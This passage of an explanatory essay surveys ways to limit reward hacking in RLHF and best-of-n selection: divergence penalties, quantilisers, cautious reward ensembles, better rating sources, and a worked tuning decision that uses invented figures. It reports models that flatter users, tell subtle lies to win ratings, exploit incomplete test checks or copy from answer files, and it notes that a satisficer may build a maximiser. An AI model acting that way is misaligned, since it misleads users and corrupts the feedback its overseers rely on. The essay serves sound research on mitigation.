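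*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a smaller benefit from the softer rule in models that control robots. It compared several settings of the rule, each choosing from 75 candidates. Moderate settings beat ordinary best-of-n when the scorer misjudged how the robot would move, but no single setting was best on both measures of success for every kind of error.

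A developer who has no true scores may still find signs of over-optimisation in the ratings alone. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies questions that have right and wrong answers. Suppose both kinds of answer are equally common, but right answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Above about 4.6 points, wrong answers outnumber right ones, so choosing the highest-scoring of n answers will usually select a wrong one if n is large enough. The paper estimates this risk from the shape of the scores, but its method is designed for scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. It is not yet known whether the method works when wrong answers score higher on average, as they might with raters who like flattery.

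### Penalties for moving away from a baseline

A KL penalty takes little compute and needs no measure of true value during the run. But in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it did no better than stopping early and left a wider gap between the proxy score and the true score.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because the model still optimises a flawed score, only within a smaller range. The paper adds that some large training runs now succeed without one when the reward comes from fixed rules.

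Penalties other than KL may work better. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio q/p, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, so rare, extreme changes increase it much more. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a model that gave extreme answers once in 10,000 replies had a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats, but its chi-squared divergence would be about ten million.

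*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested this penalty in several simulations, including ones from Pan and colleagues' work on flawed rewards. The researchers penalised changes in the situations a system reaches instead of in its individual actions, since a small change in steering can take a car somewhere very different. This improved the true reward in every simulation. The chi-squared penalty often did better than the KL penalty, and its results depended less on its exact strength.

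*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the KL penalty "works decently well". Penalising steep gradients during training, which favours solutions that small adjustments to the model barely affect, did clearly better than the KL penalty when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, keeping the KL penalty and periodically resetting its baseline to a newer version of the model did slightly better than penalising gradients. But resetting means the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model, a drawback that these scores may not show.

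Limiting optimisation at one stage of training may not limit the damage at the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a model on preference data with weak, medium and strong penalties, then trained each one further against a group of reward models. They measured the damage as the accumulated excess of the proxy score over true accuracy. This was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so the version with the strongest penalty did worst. The evidence is weak, because three numbers fall in that order by chance one time in six and the excess was negative for most of the training. The researchers attributed the result to stronger penalties making a model's answers less varied, but the three versions' answers were about equally varied before the second stage.

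### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit, the quantiliser, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI. A quantiliser ranks ordinary options by their expected score and picks at random from the best fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A baseline defines what counts as ordinary, for example by how likely a person would be to take each action. At q = 1 the system imitates the baseline, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

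A quantiliser never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's, even if nobody knows which options are harmful. For example, if q = 0.01 and a person would choose a harmful action once in a million decisions, the quantiliser would choose it at most once in 10,000, and only if the action scored in the top 1%. A maximiser would choose it every time if it had the highest score.

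Best-of-100 has the same limit on harm, because it also makes no option more than 100 times as likely. But if scores follow a normal distribution, the quantiliser's choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. Taylor showed that no method with the same limit can achieve a higher expected score than the quantiliser.

Reducing q raises the average score slowly but the possible harm quickly. Suppose a score is accurate except that it ignores one harm, which averages 0.01 standard deviations per ordinary decision.

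| q | Average lead in score | Most harm the quantiliser could do | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The best guarantee is near q = 0.025. To find that value, a developer has to know roughly how much hidden harm ordinary behaviour does, which may be as hard to measure as true value itself.

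Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation in three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a fully optimised system leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers, which learned from the best-scoring fraction q of human play, beat full optimisation on the true score in all three games. They clearly beat imitation of all the human play in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse in the other two.

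Carey also showed that the guarantee holds when the score misses harms but can fail when it also misses large benefits. Ordinary behaviour may then look safe on average only because a few excellent actions offset some terrible ones, and the quantiliser may select the terrible ones. A developer can approximate a quantiliser with q = 0.01 by drawing 1,000 options and picking one at random from the top ten, but how to train a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter.

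### Why "good enough" may not be safe

Quantilising is a version of satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough. A simpler version would let a system carry out any plan that scores above a threshold. The encyclopaedia entry *Mild optimization* illustrates the problem with this rule using a machine whose task is to paint one car pink. If the threshold is a 95% chance of success, an ordinary plan passes, but so does one that uses enormous resources to reach 99.999999%. A plan to build a second machine that maximises the chance of success would also pass. Yudkowsky and the researcher Stuart Armstrong have both argued that a satisficer may turn into, or build, a maximiser.

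MIRI replies that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilise. If people in the baseline almost never build one, the quantiliser almost never will. How often they do depends on whose behaviour forms the baseline. Starting a large training run would be bizarre for a hotel receptionist but is routine for a machine-learning engineer.

### Cautious reward models

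An ordinary reward model gives an answer a single score, without showing how reliable it is. One remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. Suppose all ten models in an ensemble give one answer 6 points, while eight give a second answer 8 points and two give it 2. Choosing by average score selects the second answer, by 6.8 to 6, but choosing by lowest score selects the first, by 6 to 2.

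Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a formula that includes both rules as extreme cases:

cautious score = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is each model's score. A very large β gives the average score, and a very small β gives the lowest. At β = 1, the disputed answer gets 3.6. A popular shortcut subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the average, but it can subtract too much. At β = 0.5, it gives the disputed answer 0.4, which is lower than any model's score, while the full formula gives 2.8.

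Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments. They cite earlier work in which using an ensemble's lowest estimate worked less well than using its average, because the ensemble was too small or its members made similar mistakes. With only five members, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

A second approach lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score. They used best-of-n with up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, and trained the small network only on the first of three sets of problems.

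| Correct answers, at the best n → at n = 512 | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the damage from heavy selection, though on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked even better. Part of caution's benefit may come from lowering the rank of badly formatted answers. In one example, the reward model had given a high score to a long, wrong answer that left out the required final line, and caution moved it close to the bottom of the ranking.

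Both methods are likely to miss flattery, because it is common and reward models score it similarly. Ten reward models trained on the choices of people who like being agreed with will all give high scores to answers that agree with the user. Wahi makes the same point about panels of AI judges, which can all give higher scores to long answers or familiar phrases.

### Improving the rating itself

Only a better source of information can correct a mistake that most raters share. One such source is hindsight feedback, where people give a rating after they have seen the outcome. In the earlier booking example, users saw through 20% of subtle lies, so a subtle lie earned 7.4 points on average and an honest answer only 3. Suppose the company asks for ratings the next day instead, when 70% of the deceived users have discovered that they have no table. By then 76% of users know about the lie, so it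 earns 2.9 points on average and training narrowly favours honesty.

In Liang and colleagues' 2025 shopping experiments, simulated outcomes gave a similar benefit without the wait for real ones. But a simulation can be wrong, and using real outcomes depends on people replying and on the harm appearing before they give their second rating. A very capable system might also try to control what people see before then.

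Another way is to help raters, for example with a second AI that checks claims against their sources. The help has to be good enough that honesty scores higher than lying. If it raises the share of subtle lies that users catch from 20% to 60%, lying still averages 4.2 points, more than honesty does. A developer can measure this share by planting errors, including subtle ones, and counting how many the assisted raters find.

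A third way is to replace opinions with checkable results, such as whether a program passes its tests. This removes the incentive to please a rater, but a model can exploit incomplete checks, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' programming experiment. Even a trivial check can distort training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a small model that earned separate rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Without a safeguard, the model focused on formatting, which hurt its accuracy.

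Wahi suggests restricting what a system can reach, so that it can't open the file of answers and copy from it. A developer can also add a few impossible questions whose recorded answers are deliberately wrong. A system that gives one of these answers has probably found the file, although it could also be a coincidence or a fault in the test.

Leading developers disclose little about how much weight human ratings carry in their training, so outsiders cannot quantify it for 2026. In June, Hahami and colleagues still called RLHF the dominant way to align language models with what users want. Rewards based on automatic checks work well for mathematics and programming, so human ratings probably matter most for tone, personal advice and other things that cannot be checked automatically.

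### Objections to holding back

One objection is that many mild steps add up to a strong one. Wahi notes that a limit on each round of changes does not limit the total. Quantilisers have the same problem, and MIRI reports Taylor's finding that they behave poorly when decisions repeat. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices, and a person makes each one independently 1% of the time. The person will cause the disaster once in a million attempts on average. If those choices are exactly the top-scoring 1% at each step, using a separate quantiliser with q = 0.01 for each step will cause it every time.

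The remedy is to apply one limit to the whole sequence of decisions, measured from a fixed baseline. This is safer but leaves the system little room to improve. Suppose no sequence of 1,000 decisions may become more than 100 times as likely as in the baseline. If the system spreads that allowance evenly, it can make each choice at most about 0.5% more likely.

There may also be no baseline that is both safe and useful. If one ordinary action in 100 is disastrous, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 provides no guarantee of safety. And if nobody has cured a disease before, the best 1% of ordinary plans may not contain a cure. A developer can divide a new task into familiar parts, such as experiments that a scientist might run anyway, but this brings back the danger from repeated decisions. Goldilocks' law suggests that gentle pressure can still help, but it doesn't establish how much is safe.

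Competition is the hardest objection to answer, because users choose partly by the same impressions that distort ratings. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to a chatbot that had taken their side. A company that limits optimisation can therefore lose more in ratings than it gains in quality. In the earlier best-of-n curve, choosing among 25 answers improved true quality as much as choosing among 1,400. If ratings are normally distributed, a company that stops at 25 will have an average rating about 1.4 standard deviations lower than a rival that goes to 1,400, even though their answers are equally good.

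A company doesn't always lose so much by limiting the optimisation. Stray and colleagues' less divisive rankings barely changed the time people spent on Facebook and X. Users also object to excesses they can see, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. In private advice they mostly can't see them, so a company that limits them gets little credit. A public test of flattery that every company had to take would make the difference visible, but companies would have to agree on the test or a regulator would have to impose one.

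### A worked decision

Suppose a team wants to tune an assistant on 30,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It first needs measures that don't depend on users' approval. Specialists will judge 1,000 answers from each saved version without knowing which version wrote them. The team will also describe 500 quarrels to the assistant, once from each person's side, and count how often it tells both people they were right.

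Next, the team removes ratings from conversations in which users asked for a verdict on their own behaviour, because it knows which way those ratings are biased. It will ask some of these users a week later how things turned out. It also adds a penalty for KL divergence from the current version, measured over whole answers. The amount of data suggests a ceiling of about 6 nats, but the team expects to stop well before that.

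It writes down the stopping rule before training starts. The run ends after two falls in a row in the specialists' judgements, or if the share of quarrels in which both sides hear that they were right rises more than five percentage points above its starting level. Nobody may waive the rule because users like the new version. With invented figures, the run might go like this:

| Distance from the version in use (nats) | Thumbs-up | Specialists call the answer sound | Both sides told they were right |
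|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 74% | 12% |
| 1 | 74% | 78% | 13% |
| 2 | 77% | 80% | 16% |
| 3 | 79% | 79% | 24% |

The quarrel test ends the run at 3 nats, when thumbs-up ratings are still rising and the specialists have noticed almost nothing. The team must then choose between the versions at 1 and 2 nats. With 1,000 answers each, the two-point difference in soundness and the three-point rise in flattery could both easily be chance. Many of the assistant's users ask for personal advice, so the team chooses the version at 1 nat and gives up three points of approval. A team whose assistant only answers technical questions could reasonably choose 2 nats.

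Before release, the team tests its choice once on questions it has not used before. Without an independent way to judge answers, the team would do better not to train on the ratings at all, though it could still read the thumbs-down conversations to look for faults. In the next round of tuning, the team measures distance from the same original version, so the first nat of distance is already used up.
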